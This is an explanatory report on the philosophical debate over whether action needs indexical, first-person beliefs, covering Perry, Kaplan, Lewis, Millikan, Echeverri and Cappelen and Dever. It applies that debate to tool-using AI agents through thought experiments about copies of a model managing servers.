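# Whether tool-using AI agents need indexical beliefs to act

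## Indexical beliefs and tool-using agents: the question

An indexical is an expression whose referent depends on the context of use. "I" refers to whoever says it, "here" to where it is said and "now" to when it is said, so two people can use the same sentence, with the same meaning, and contradict each other. Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, gives a standard list from the philosopher David Kaplan, which includes pronouns such as "I", "you" and "she", the demonstratives "this" and "that", adverbs such as "here", "now" and "yesterday", and the adjectives "actual" and "present". Many philosophers hold that the beliefs people express with such words play a special role in action. According to the essential-indexical thesis, a complete explanation of any action must cite an indexical belief or desire.

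Hector-Neri Castañeda drew attention to the problem in the 1960s, and John Perry and David Lewis published its best-known cases between 1977 and 1979. Ruth Millikan argued against the thesis in 1990, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever did so in a book in 2013. Most of the argument has been about imagined people. Language models connected to software tools are a different sort of test case. They at least appear to act, and an engineer can change their inputs, and what their outputs connect to, one piece at a time.

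### Perry's cases

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. Finally he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped and rearranged the sack.

Some change in Perry's beliefs explains why he stopped, but it is hard to say what he came to believe. Suppose he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess. That explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and this second belief is itself indexical. Perry points out that believing "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained his behaviour just as well if he had also believed "I am de Gaulle". Replacing the name with a description leaves the same problem. He might have thought of himself as the only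 bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. If he had shaved and gone to a different store but forgotten both, the description would not have fitted him, but his belief that he was making a mess would still have been true.

The example of the professor who is late for a meeting illustrates the corresponding point about time. He wants to be punctual and knows that the department meeting begins at noon, but at noon he is sitting motionless in his office. Then he suddenly gets moving. He believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief can hardly explain why his behaviour changed. His new belief is that the meeting starts now. Philosophers call this a *de nunc* belief, which is a belief about the present time as present. They call a belief about oneself as oneself a *de se* belief.

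Perry argues that the shopper could have had a belief about the right man and still kept up the chase. Suppose he had seen his own reflection at the end of the aisle, taken it for another shopper, and thought "he is making a mess". He would have believed, truly and of John Perry, that he was making a mess, but he would have sped up to catch the man he saw.

Perry's (1977) bear example in *Frege on Demonstratives* carries over most directly to machines because it involves two agents. A bear is about to attack one of two people, and both believe that the bear is about to attack that person. The one in danger rolls up in a ball and keeps still, while the other runs for help. They believe the same thing but behave differently. If each of them thinks "a bear is about to attack me", their beliefs concern different people, yet both roll up in a ball. Perry concludes that we have to separate what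 someone believes from the state he is in when he believes it, and that the state explains the action. Similarly, good-hearted shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" all look into their carts, although there is no one person they all believe is making a mess.

Each of these stories shows a person failing to do a particular thing because they lacked a particular indexical belief, but none shows that every action needs such a belief. Morgan (2023), in *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, compares them with a case that has no indexical in it. Someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because she doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are names for Venus). If her problem is the same as the shopper's, then the shopper's case illustrates a general fact about having two ways of thinking of one thing, and "I" is only an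 instance of it. Cappelen, Dever and Ofra Magidor hold roughly this view, though Morgan reports that most philosophers do not.

### Character, content and the two gods

The vocabulary for describing the bear case precisely comes from Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, a text that had circulated in manuscript since the 1970s. Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence in a context is what someone says by using it there. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today and another says it tomorrow, the contents differ. The character of an expression is the rule that fixes its content in each context; for "I", the rule is that it refers to the speaker or writer. Kaplan represents both as functions:

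- Character: contexts → contents
- Content: circumstances → extensions

A circumstance is a possible state of the world, usually together with a time, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value. The character of "I am in danger", applied to a context in which Anna is speaking, yields the content that Anna is in danger. That content is true in circumstances where something threatens Anna and false in the rest. When Ben says the same sentence, the same character yields the content that Ben is in danger. A non-indexical expression has a constant character, so it contributes the same content whoever uses it.

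In these terms, the two people who both roll up in a ball share a character, and the two who act differently share a content. Kaplan agrees with Perry that character is what bears on action. In his own example, a man sees a reflection in a window of someone whose trousers appear to be on fire, and what he does next depends on whether he thinks "His trousers are on fire" or "My trousers are on fire". Kaplan also imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose upbringing keeps their mental states matched in every detail. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was". They are in the same cognitive state, but one of them is wrong. Kaplan deliberately keeps names out of the example, because if each twin had a name for himself, one would be ready to say "I am Castor" and the other would not, so their mental states would no longer match. Two running copies of one computer program, with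 identical inputs, come closer to this kind of match than any human twins could.

A thinker can have an indexical thought without being able to identify its referent in any other way. A kidnapped heiress in the trunk of a car, with no idea what time it is or where she is, can think "It is quiet here now", and on Kaplan's account "here" and "now" still refer directly to that place and that moment.

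In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so learning a proposition narrows down which world one lives in. He begins with Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building but still does not know who or where he is. In Lewis's own example, two gods inhabit one world and know every proposition true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They have no more propositions to learn, so they lack some knowledge that is not propositional. On Lewis's theory, belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself, and a god who found out which one he was would ascribe more properties to himself without believing any more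 propositions.

A critic could object that there is a proposition the gods do not know. There may be a second world, qualitatively just like theirs, where the two have traded places, and neither god knows which world is his. Lewis grants the second world for the sake of argument and supposes the gods know that they do not live in it. Their own world still has two mountains, and each god could, for all he knows, be on either one.

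Lewis's case of the gods is about knowledge, so it does not by itself give us a theory of action. The gods keep throwing manna and thunderbolts without knowing who throws which. A defender of the essential-indexical thesis can say that each still thinks something like "I shall throw this". Even so, a being can evidently keep acting while quite ignorant of which agent it is.

### A tool-using agent

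A tool-using agent consists of a language model, tools and a harness. The language model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. The tools are functions that other software can run, for instance to search the web, read a file, send an email or move a robot's arm. The harness is ordinary software that connects the two. It builds the model's input, carries out the tool calls in the model's output (structured requests that name a function and its arguments) and feeds the results back in. The model itself only produces text, so whether anything happens, and on which machine, depends on the wiring, meaning the route from the output to the thing that moves or changes.

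### Three claims about what action needs

It is easy to construct something like the bear case for such agents. Suppose two copies of one model each look after a server, and both receive a report that server B has run out of disk space. The copy on B should delete old logs, and the copy on A should alert an engineer. If their inputs are identical, the copies will produce the same output, apart from any randomness in how the system picks its words. An engineer could get the right action on each server in several ways. She could add the sentence "You are running on server B" to one copy's input. She could add a bare entry, "host: B", and train the model to act differently depending on the entry's value. Or she could leave the inputs alone, let both copies ask to delete logs on B, and set up the harness on A to turn any request about another machine into an alert.

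These designs suggest three different views of what the shopper was missing, and discussions of the essential indexical do not always keep them apart.

The strongest claim, which this report calls the indexical claim, is that action needs an indexical belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024) calls this thesis "Necessity" and formulates it as the claim that explaining or rationalising an action requires indexical beliefs, desires or intentions. Even this covers several claims. Morgan observes that some writers require only some indexical thought or other, while others seem to require several kinds, about place as well as time. He separates "every intentional action involves an I-thought" from "every intentional action involves a now-thought", and objects that both sides of the debate have assumed that these are either both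 true or both false. He rejects the first and accepts the second.

A weaker view, the self-representation claim, is that action needs some special representation of oneself, which may or may not be indexical. Millikan's position is a version of this claim, since she holds that the self-thought behind action works as a name, not an indexical. The "host: B" design is a crude mechanical analogue. "B" refers to the same server whoever reads it, and it is special in one system only because of its role there.

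The wiring claim is weaker still. It holds that an agent can act without representing itself as the one who will act, as long as its output is reliably linked to an effector, which is whatever does the moving or changing, such as an arm or a program that deletes files. The agent may still need any number of beliefs about the world and about what it wants to bring about. Magidor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points in this direction in remarking that "hard-wired, physiological constraints" can lead two people with all the same beliefs to act quite differently.

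Anyone who thinks that action needs an I-belief must also accept the self-representation claim, because an I-belief is a special representation of oneself. But one can accept the self-representation claim without thinking that action needs indexicals. A now-belief represents a time, not an agent, so if Morgan is right, action needs an indexical but no representation of the self.

### What evidence from a machine could show

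The indexical and self-representation claims are both claims that something is necessary for action, so a single clear counterexample to either one refutes it. Cappelen and Dever (2017) insist in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* that one action with a complete explanation that cites no indexical attitude is enough to refute their opponents. A single supporting case, however, does not prove either claim. If a machine fails without a self-identifier (a name, number or token that identifies which agent it is), then its task required one given its design, but other tasks and other designs might not.

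A language model's use of "I" is weak evidence that it has indexical beliefs, because it also writes "I" when producing lines for a character in a story. Perry treats readiness to utter the sentence as one criterion for being in the belief state, but he is describing articulate and sincere adults. The absence of "I" also proves little, because a camera image already shows the scene from the camera's position. Kaplan's distinction suggests a better test, which is to look for an internal state that is the same in every copy of the agent but concerns a different copy in each, and then alter that state to see whether the behaviour changes. If an agent acts and a thorough search finds no such state, that counts against the claim that agents need indexical beliefs to act. The claim about "now" needs a separate test, because the harness can supply the timing. If a scheduler starts the agent at noon,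 the agent will be on time for the professor's meeting with no clock in its input, so the test must determine whether anything in the model still functions as "now".

The self-representation claim can be tested by removing the self-identifier from the input, or replacing it with a false one, and measuring the effect on performance. If performance collapses and an arbitrary number restores it, the system needed information about which agent it was, and a non-indexical identifier supplied it. If performance does not change, the experimenter still has to check whether the model got the same information elsewhere, such as from a file path containing the server's name or from the position of its own arm in a picture.

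To test the wiring claim, one keeps the model and its input the same and changes where the output goes. If the logs now disappear from a different machine, the wiring, rather than any belief of the model's, determined which machine the agent acted on. Nobody disputes that some link from output to the world is necessary, since a paralysed person fails to act whatever she believes. The dispute is over whether that link is all that is needed, and this test can't settle it. A thermostat has a very reliable link to its boiler, but few people would say that it acts for reasons. Someone who thinks that action requires an I-belief can therefore accept that a rewired agent does its job perfectly well and still deny that it acts. Answering this objection requires an account of what makes a process an action, and the account must not assume from the start that the first person is part of it.

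## Millikan: the self-thought that drives action is not indexical

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan agrees with Perry that the shopper needed a special kind of thought before he could stop and deal with his own cart, but she denies that the thought was indexical. She thinks it is special because of its psychological role (what it does in the shopper's mind), not because of the rule that settles what it refers to. The 2001 revision goes further than the 1990 original and concludes that thought contains no indexicals at all, whether for "I", "here" or "now".

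Millikan rejects the idea that indexical thoughts orient a thinker in the world. Kaplan had asked whether he dared call the context-sensitivity of mental states "ego orientation", and Millikan answers that he should not. She thinks people have been misled because they imagine an indexical as a finger pointing from here to its object, and then imagine the same finger inside the head, guiding action.

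### Indexical relations and practical relations

Every indexical depends on a relation between a token (one particular utterance or inscription of the word) and the thing the token refers to. Millikan calls this the indexical adapting relation. For "I", the referent produced the token, and for "here", the referent is near the place where the token originated. Someone who wants to act on the referent needs to know a different relation, the one between the referent and herself. To work that out from the indexical, she would have to combine her own relation to the token with the token's relation to its referent.

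Knowing where an indexical token is and how its referent is related to it often doesn't help us find the referent. Suppose an undated postcard arrives from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, with the message "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". The reader knows that Alvin caused this token of "I" and that it is in her hand, but this doesn't help her find him. The same would be true if the token were in her head. Suppose thoughts of Iris Murdoch were indexicals that referred to Murdoch because her baptism began the causal chain behind them. A thinker who understood this perfectly would still have no idea where Murdoch was. Similarly, someone who sees an object through trick mirrors has a percept that the object caused, but she will reach in the wrong direction. Vision does normally show an object's distance and direction, but this is additional information that we could not derive from the fact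 that the object caused the percept.

Most of the relations that action requires are nothing like indexical ones. An agent has to take account of how heavy a thing is relative to her strength, or how wide a gap is relative to how far she can leap, and no indexical gets its referent from such relations. She also does not always have to perceive what she acts on. If a guard tells a prisoner that the catch on her cell door is under her left index finger, she only needs to know how to press that finger.

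These examples show that indexicality in general does not orient a thinker, but they leave the case of "I" open. A mental "I" would refer to whoever was thinking it, so the thinker and the referent would be the same person. If that person is in danger, the fact that she is also the one deciding what to do is highly relevant to action. Millikan therefore needs a separate argument for "I", which she bases on what it takes to understand an indexical.

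### Reading an indexical

A reader cannot learn from a token of "I" who produced it. She has to know that already, which is why Alvin had to sign the card. Similarly, a shout of "here" in the dark doesn't help someone who is deaf in one ear and can't tell where sounds come from. Perry discussed a postcard that reads "I am having a good time now" and has an illegible signature and postmark. He said that it is true if whoever wrote it was having a good time when they wrote it. Millikan objects that this only gives us a way to find out what the card means. The message is about a particular person and time, and a reader who doesn't know which person and time has not received it.

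On Millikan's definition, a sign is indexical only if its interpreter uses the context to work out what it refers to. To apply this to thought, she has to explain what it is to identify a referent in thought, and she does so through inference. A thinker who believes that Alvin is in Rome and that Alvin is tired can conclude that someone in Rome is tired. With names, the thinker only has to match one token of "Alvin" with another. If the second piece of information came from a card with "I am tired" written on it, the thinker could combine it with the first only after working out who wrote the card.

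Nobody uses that second procedure for thoughts about themselves. A person who thinks that she is hungry and that she has an apple combines the two thoughts without first checking who is having each one. She treats the two self-thoughts as having the same referent because they are tokens of the same type, as people do with names.

Millikan rejects the suggestion that the relevant context is the head in which the thought occurs. She argues that her own system of thought doesn't include tokens in other people's heads, so she never has to tell her self-thought apart from theirs. Even if all human beings thought in one universal language with a single symbol for the self, only an outside observer, such as God or a brain scanner, would have to check whose head a token was in. She compares this with a chameleon. An observer can tell from the animal's back what colour it has been sitting on, although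 the colour has no such meaning for the chameleon.

### The active self-name

Millikan calls her own self-thought "@RM", after her initials. She says that, trivially, her way of representing Ruth Millikan must have a unique connection to her dispositions to act if she is to react to news about Ruth Millikan as she would to news about nobody else. She could also have an ordinary mental name for the same woman that lacks this connection, just as someone can think of Cicero and of Tully without realising that they are one man. @RM is distinctive because it represents a person whom she knows "how to manipulate directly". Managing that person takes know-how, and she sees no reason why know-how should require indexical thoughts.

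She grants only that Perry's shopper could not have acted on the information about the torn sack while he held it just under a description or an ordinary name, and that he had to connect it with a representation that had this special functional role. She does not grant that the representation needed a context-dependent rule of reference. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* (2023) therefore classes her position as moderate, in contrast with the radical scepticism of Cappelen and Dever, who deny even that there is a special psychological kind of thought. Her view also changes the account of Perry's bear, because the two people who roll up in a ball need not share a character. Each has a private self-name, and the two names play the same role in their owners.

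Millikan still has to explain why the word "I" seems to express @RM in a way that the name "Ruth Millikan" does not. She answers that a speaker puts words in the mouth of a particular body. Anyone who understands English and knows which body she controls will know that any "I" she deliberately utters refers to that body's controller. Daniel Morgan drew the opposite conclusion in 2021, arguing that the close link between the word and the self-thought is best explained if both have the same sort of indexical rule. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* replies that a competent speaker has to accept that she is the one speaking, and that she gets this from knowing what she is doing and what "I" means. The self-thought has to refer to the right person, but how it does so makes no difference. This reply seems to meet Morgan's argument. It does not prove that the self-thought lacks an indexical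 rule, but the article claims only that nobody has yet shown a need for one.

### Acting without representing oneself

Millikan argues that the self-thought is a name, then says that even this is probably wrong. Her reason comes from her wider theory of representation. In that theory, the consumer of a representation is the system that uses it, and what the representation is about depends partly on what the consumer needs to do its job.

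Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries could tell a shopper what to buy or record what he had bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list in the second. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations do both jobs at once. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. The call directs the chicks to come and eat. It also describes the place as having food, since it only benefits them if there is food there. The call is more primitive than a description joined to an instruction. A chick that formed a belief about where the food was would have to combine it with a desire to eat and draw a practical conclusion. Millikan assumes that chicks don't reason this way and that the call leads directly to the movement.

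Millikan thinks human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations too. An intention to go to Boston on Friday directs the traveller's behaviour and also describes her future, so that she can plan around it. The active self-name would then be the name for oneself that occurs in one's intentions, but Millikan suspects that intentions do not usually contain one. A person talking to herself thinks "And now to bed", with no mention of who is going. A note handed to her that reads "Close the door, please" has no word for her either. She can also walk towards a church without seeing any part of herself.

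A representation can carry information about something without having a part that stands for it. For example, a honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance shows the direction of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for any of the three. If one did, changing it could produce a dance about the direction of nectar relative to the moon, or about danger. Bees use the dance for only one purpose, so it doesn't need such parts. Vision likewise shows where things are from the viewer's position and has no component that one could alter to show them from somebody else's. An intention also guides only the person who has it, so it doesn't have to specify her, much as a harness can run a tool call on its own machine although the call doesn't specify a machine.

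This takes Millikan most of the way from the self-representation claim to the wiring claim. In routine action, the link from a person's intentions to her own limbs settles whose limbs will move. Millikan only "suspects" this, and she says only that the self is not "routinely" represented. The second qualification matters because the shopper had to connect information about a person he had picked out by the trail of sugar with his own conduct. If his intention to straighten the sack contained nothing that stood for him, it is hard to say what he discovered just before he formed it. Bees never face this problem, because no bee receives a dance about some forager and has to find out whether it is that forager.

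Artiga raises a difficulty for the wider theory in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, arguing that adding pushmi-pullyu representations to the core of theories like Millikan's, which derive content from biological function, implies that all representations are of this kind, which makes the category much less useful. If so, calling intentions pushmi-pullyu representations would not distinguish them from ordinary beliefs or explain what makes a self-name active. The argument from the bee dance would still hold, because it requires only that a representation's consumer always uses it on behalf of the same individual.

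### "Here" and "now"

Millikan can explain "here" fairly easily. A thought that something is here is a thought that it is close to the thinker, and a thought about a relation need not be indexical. More precisely, though, the thought is that the thing is close to the thinker now, and Millikan cannot treat "now" as she treated "I", because a person's self-thoughts always concern the same person, while each new now-thought concerns a different time.

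Millikan answers that when Perry's professor realises that the meeting is now, the time of his thought represents the time of the meeting, but this doesn't make the thought indexical. She compares it to a scale drawing. On a plan of a building, a centimetre may stand for a metre. On a life-size drawing of a cross-stitch pattern, a centimetre stands for a centimetre, and nobody would call it an indexical referring to itself. Similarly, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers, the time and place of the splash represent the time and place of the danger. The professor doesn't have to find out separately when he is having the thought, whereas the reader of a postcard has to find out who wrote it. If he mistakenly thinks an hour later that the meeting is now, he has had a different thought rather than the same thought in a new context, just as a cartographer who moves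 the dot for Chicago has made a different map.

A defender of mental indexicals can accept nearly all of this and still use the word "indexical". A rule that takes the time of a thought and delivers a content about that time is what Kaplan calls a character. Millikan avoids this result by counting the time as a feature of the sign rather than part of its context, and it isn't obvious what would settle which view is right. Her own views have changed. In 1990 she thought that percepts might be indexicals that refer to their causes. She withdrew this in the revision because someone looking at Aunt Alice in the distance may seem to see Aunt Nellie, who did not cause the experience. *Defending Moderate De Se Skepticism* reports that in a 2012 paper she again allowed that thought might have counterparts of "here" and "now". Her case against a mental "I" is therefore more secure than her case against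 a mental "now", which some philosophers consider the only indexical that action requires.

Perry thinks that Millikan was attacking a claim he never made. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he describes a committee member, Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that a meeting starts at noon, looks at her watch, says that it starts now and dashes off. He says the word "now" is essential because it lets Fred understand why she left. He did not mean that Jane had a mental indexical. He also agrees with Millikan about perception, and holds that someone who sees a mug of beer in front of him can reach for it without any "indexical idea". The two are therefore closer than the title of her paper suggests, although many other philosophers do hold the view she attacks.

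### Echeverri's reply

Echeverri (2021), in *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, defends the view that the concept we express with "I" is indexical. He begins with the concept's function. Some channels, such as the sense of where one's own limbs are, normally carry information only about their owner. Others, such as mirrors and speech, can carry information about anyone. In his example, an angry teacher shouts "Please, leave the room!" without saying whom he means. A pupil, Santiago, looks round at Laura, who always gets good grades, and at Paul, who is the teacher's nephew. He concludes "He is talking to me" and decides to go. Echeverri calls this step anchoring. In another step, which he calls articulation, someone who sees a ball flying at her makes explicit what vision had left unstated, and thinks "That ball is approaching me". Once either step has put information in this form, the thinker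 can use it in the same inferences, which may lead to an action or just to another belief.

He then compares two rules that might fix what the self-concept refers to:

- Reflexive rule: whenever *I* occurs in a thought, it refers to whoever is thinking that thought.
- Millian rule: *Santiago* stands for Santiago.

The second is the rule for a Millian name, whose meaning is simply its bearer. Echeverri chooses between them using two principles about explanation. One is that a representation succeeds because of how it relates to the world. A map of New York gets people to restaurants in New York, while a map of Paris would do so only by luck. The other is that a good explanation is neither too vague nor too specific. If a bus killed Johnny, it is too vague to say that an object hit him, because a pillow is also an object. It is too specific to say that a bus hit him at the speed of light, because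 that implies that no warning could have saved him.

If Santiago had known his own name but forgotten that it was his, he would have thought "He is talking to Santiago" and stayed in his seat. The Millian rule holds both in this case and when he leaves, so by itself it is too vague to explain his leaving. To fix this, Millikan adds that the self-name connects with abilities and dispositions to act. Echeverri objects that this makes the explanation too specific, since Santiago might think "He is talking to me" and resolve to stay out of defiance, or only wonder when the teacher will stop bullying him. Echeverri argues that the reflexive rule fits all of these cases, because whatever Santiago does after thinking "me" presupposes that the person he is thinking of is the one doing the thinking.

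He also answers her argument about reading. Psychologists talk of mental maps without supposing that anyone inside the head compares them with landmarks. Likewise, he says, a thought can get its reference from an indexical relation without anyone interpreting it. It also doesn't matter that one person's self-thoughts always refer to the same person, since the same type of concept refers to different people when different people use it. This seems right as far as it goes. If "indexical" describes how a thought gets its referent, then Millikan has shown only that people don't read their self-thoughts as they would a postcard, which doesn't rule out that those thoughts are indexical.

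Echeverri's case against Millikan's positive view is weaker. Millikan says that the self-name connects with know-how, and adds in a note that abilities are very different from mere causal dispositions. Someone who knows how to leave a room can still stay in it. She also uses inference to explain what identifying a referent is, so she can say that Santiago combines his self-thought with his wish to defy the teacher. Echeverri expects a repair of roughly this kind, and replies that any repair would weaken the principle that a representation's relation to the world explains its success, a principle Millikan relies on.

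But Echeverri's own reflexive rule needs the same kind of supplement. It determines whom a token refers to but doesn't ensure that the thinker uses that fact. Suppose two servers each stamp their log entries with the word SELF, which by convention refers to whichever machine wrote the entry. If no program on either machine ever reads the stamp, this convention, a close counterpart of the reflexive rule, doesn't guide anything the machines do. Echeverri imagines a shopper who thinks "I am making a mess" and carries on with the chase. The rule is true of that shopper's thought too. To exclude him, we have to say how people normally use the concept, which means describing its functional role.

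Echeverri's account has the advantage of generality because it has one rule for all thinkers, whereas Millikan's has a separate name for each. She has to explain why everyone's active self-name refers to the person whose abilities it engages. Any explanation will probably mention a relation between the name and the thinker who has it, which is close to the reflexive rule. She could accept that this relation determines whom a self-name refers to but deny that it is part of what the name means. She and Echeverri would then agree about most of the psychology.

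Echeverri claims only that an explanation of Santiago's decision that mentions an indexical is better than one that doesn't. He grants that the decision can be explained either way, and does not try to show that action requires an indexical. He also leaves open when an agent has to represent itself at all, and quotes Perry's example of someone who sees a glass of water and drinks from it, where the way eyes and arms are connected normally guarantees that the one who sees is the one who drinks. He allows that people may also have a long-standing conception of themselves that works like a name.

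## Cappelen and Dever: explaining action without first-person beliefs

Millikan thought that Perry's shopper needed a special thought about himself, but denied that it was indexical. Cappelen and Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), argue that an agent can act without any such thought. In the third chapter, they attack a thesis they call the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim: "Impersonal action rationalizations are necessarily incomplete because of a missing indexical component." A rationalization, in this sense, explains an action by citing the beliefs and desires that made it reasonable for the agent. It is impersonal if none of those beliefs and desires is first-personal.

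Much of the chapter is defensive. According to Gjelsvik's summary in *Indexicals*, Cappelen and Dever argue that explanations in general are sensitive to which name we use for a thing, so it is no surprise that we can't swap "I" for "John Perry". They also argue that nobody has given a good reason to think that rationalizations need indexicals, or shown that a body cannot move without indexical thoughts. To keep the dispute from ending in a clash of intuitions about which explanations are good, they also describe how action could work without the first person.

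### Two explanations of why François ducked

In Cappelen and Dever's main example, François ducks under a table just in time to avoid a bullet. A defender of the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim would accept the personal explanation below but call the impersonal one incomplete. Cappelen and Dever think the impersonal one is already complete.

| | Personal explanation | Impersonal explanation |
|---|---|---|
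| Belief | François is about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
| Belief | I am François | (none) |
| Belief, inferred | I am about to be shot | (none) |
| Desire | I not be shot | François not be shot |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, I will not be shot | If François ducks under the table, he will not be shot |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

The impersonal explanation attributes to François a desire about himself under his own name, which the personal explanation does not include. The desire is easy to have, and a bystander could have it too, but adding it means that Cappelen and Dever's method isn't quite what they sometimes say it is, removing the first-personal attitudes and finding that the rest still explains the action. If we crossed out every line of the personal explanation that contains "I", we would be left with one belief about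 François, which explains nothing by itself.

In a companion example, none of the agent's attitudes are about himself. Herman believes that Nora is in danger, wants her not to get hurt, and believes that she will be safe if the door is closed. He closes the door. Nora is Herman's daughter, but Cappelen and Dever say that he doesn't need to think of her as Herman's daughter. He just acts when he sees that she is in danger. This example is more radical than the first, because François at least has a name for himself, though only an ordinary one, which Millikan would consider insufficient. If the explanation of Herman's action is complete, the self-representation claim is false as well as the indexical claim.

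Because of the word "necessarily", the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim covers every action that any agent could perform. The single counterexample that would refute it therefore only has to be possible, even if no such agent has ever existed. It doesn't help the claim's defenders to say that François might have forgotten who he was and stayed on his feet. Cappelen and Dever reply that this would be a different case, and that they deliberately choose cases in which nobody is confused about identity. (José Luis Bermúdez bases an argument against them on the possibility of such confusion.)

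Some opponents object that nobody ever meant so strong a claim, only that human beings, given how they happen to work, rely on first-personal thoughts. Cappelen and Dever answer that philosophers have repeatedly defended the strong claim. They quote David Owens, for example, who wrote in 2011 that agents must think of places as "here" and "there" to act on what they know. They say the weaker claim concerns how the human mind works in detail, and that armchair reflection cannot establish it.

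### The Action Inventory Model

Suppose Anais is standing near François and has the same beliefs and the same desire about him. The impersonal explanation leaves open why he ducks and she doesn't. More generally, an agent has many intentions about how the world should go, and something must explain why only some of them lead to action. Cappelen and Dever call this the Selection Problem and propose the Action Inventory Model as a solution.

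In this model, agents form third-person intentions from their third-person beliefs and desires. François and Anais both come to intend that François duck under the table. Each also has an action inventory, the range of actions he or she can perform. An agent constantly tries to match intentions with this inventory and acts on noticing a match. An intention without a match idles, meaning it neither motivates nor rationalises anything. François can perform the action *François ducks under the table*, so he ducks. Anais can't, so her intention idles. If both also intend that Anais run for help, his intention idles and she acts on hers. Their attitudes are the same throughout, and they act differently because they can perform different actions.

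The model relies on describing actions in a way that names the agent, which Dilip Ninan has criticised. The word "notices" is also awkward, because if noticing a match meant believing "that is something I can do", the model would contain the kind of belief it was supposed to do without. To avoid this, the matching would have to work more like a program that looks up a command in a list and runs it if it is there. Stephan Torre has objected that an agent who doesn't know about one of her abilities will not use it.

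By 2017 Cappelen and Dever regretted including only one model. Readers had taken it for a theory of how people really act, or for the only alternative to first-person beliefs. They had meant it as a "proof of concept" that showed one way action could work if an impersonal explanation of it were complete. They think there are infinitely many other such models, which can be made by taking any theory in which first-personal attitudes help produce action, removing the attitudes, and supposing that a god does their job instead.

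### A helpful god and some helpful assistants

Cappelen and Dever apply the recipe to an occasionalist world, in which objects never cause anything and God brings about every effect. When one billiard ball strikes another, God moves the second ball. When Jones wants a beer and believes there is beer in the fridge, God sends Jones to the fridge. They say that Jones acts in this world just as much as he would in ours, which for all we know is also occasionalist.

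Suppose François believes that François is in danger and wants François not to be in danger. A helpful god would send him under the table at once. A less helpful god would wait until he also believed "I am François". A god with high epistemic standards would wait until François knew that François was in danger. Action in that last world would require knowledge, but nobody would conclude that action requires knowledge everywhere. Cappelen and Dever similarly conclude that only some possible agents need I-beliefs to act.

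One might object that the god acts instead of François, or that the two act together. Cappelen and Dever reply that we can make the god less like a person until it is only a force that sustains the link between attitudes and movements. The god is then in effect a law of nature connecting François's attitudes about François with his body, and the example has become a version of the wiring claim.

Cappelen and Dever point out a much easier way to show that a creature can act without first-personal attitudes. A creature might scratch its nose whenever it believes that two and two make four and wants a sandwich. If an action is any event that beliefs and desires cause, the scratching counts as one. They don't rely much on this example, because many philosophers think that attitudes have to cause an action in the right way. François is a better example, since his ducking makes sense given what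 he believes and wants.

Cappelen and Dever don't think the god needs first-person beliefs, and they say that even if it did, François would still be a counterexample. A god with direct control over reality could intend that there be a beer on the table, and there would be one. They also imagine a demigod, Semiramis, who can produce beer this way but not biscuits. She doesn't need any beliefs about her limits. She might intend things at random and sometimes succeed, or painful shocks might have trained her not to form intentions about biscuits.

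Jeeve Stobs, an absent-minded chief executive, is a more worldly example. He never keeps track of where he or anything else is. When he wants a beer he says "Beer!", and an assistant brings him one. When he says "Go to Palo Alto!", an assistant carries him to a car and drives him there. He doesn't have to know where the assistants are, because they stay close to him. A critic could say that he must still know where his own mouth is in order to give orders. Cappelen and Dever therefore suppose that he becomes too distracted even for that, and that the assistants install equipment to monitor his brain. When the equipment shows that he wants to make a call, they bring him the phone. The assistants do roughly what a harness does for a language model.

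This final version answers the objection about his mouth, but it makes it harder to believe that Stobs is acting. Someone who wants a phone and then receives one has had a wish granted, and people often want things they have decided not to pursue. The case is more convincing if the equipment detects his intentions and ignores mere desires. Cappelen and Dever would add that we are not so different from Stobs, since we decide to reach for a glass and brain systems we know nothing about work out the details.

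### Robbie the Robot

Robbie is the example closest to a real machine. Its programmers begin with basic actions, movements of its parts that happen when current flows along certain wires. They combine these into sequences labelled "lift", "walk" and so on. Cameras, microphones and a GPS receiver supply an objective map, with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. The map includes Robbie as just another object, labelled "R".

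The programmers now write a routine called "put book on table". To see how it works, suppose that the map is flat, with distances in metres, and that it contains the following entries:

- R at (2, 3)
- a red book at (2, 5)
- a blue book at (9, 3)
- a table at (6, 5)

The routine first selects the book nearest to R, which is the red one, 2 metres away; the blue one is 7 metres away. It then runs movements that reduce the distance between R and the red book, followed by movements that bring Robbie's appendages into contact with it. Finally, it uses those appendages to move the book the 4 metres to the table. The routine never consults an entry meaning "this one is me". Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie doesn't in any sense know which object it is, and that this doesn't stop it from moving the book.

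Cappelen and Dever concede that Robbie probably doesn't act yet, because it only carries out orders. So they add goals in the form of target maps, which show how the world should be. When Robbie's current map is similar enough to one of these targets, by a measure the programmers chose, Robbie starts changing the world to match that target. Cappelen and Dever can't see why this wouldn't be action, and they challenge anyone who disagrees to say what is missing without assuming that action needs the first person. They also reject the charge that Robbie now has first-person beliefs, unless "first-personal" is just a name for whatever beliefs produce action.

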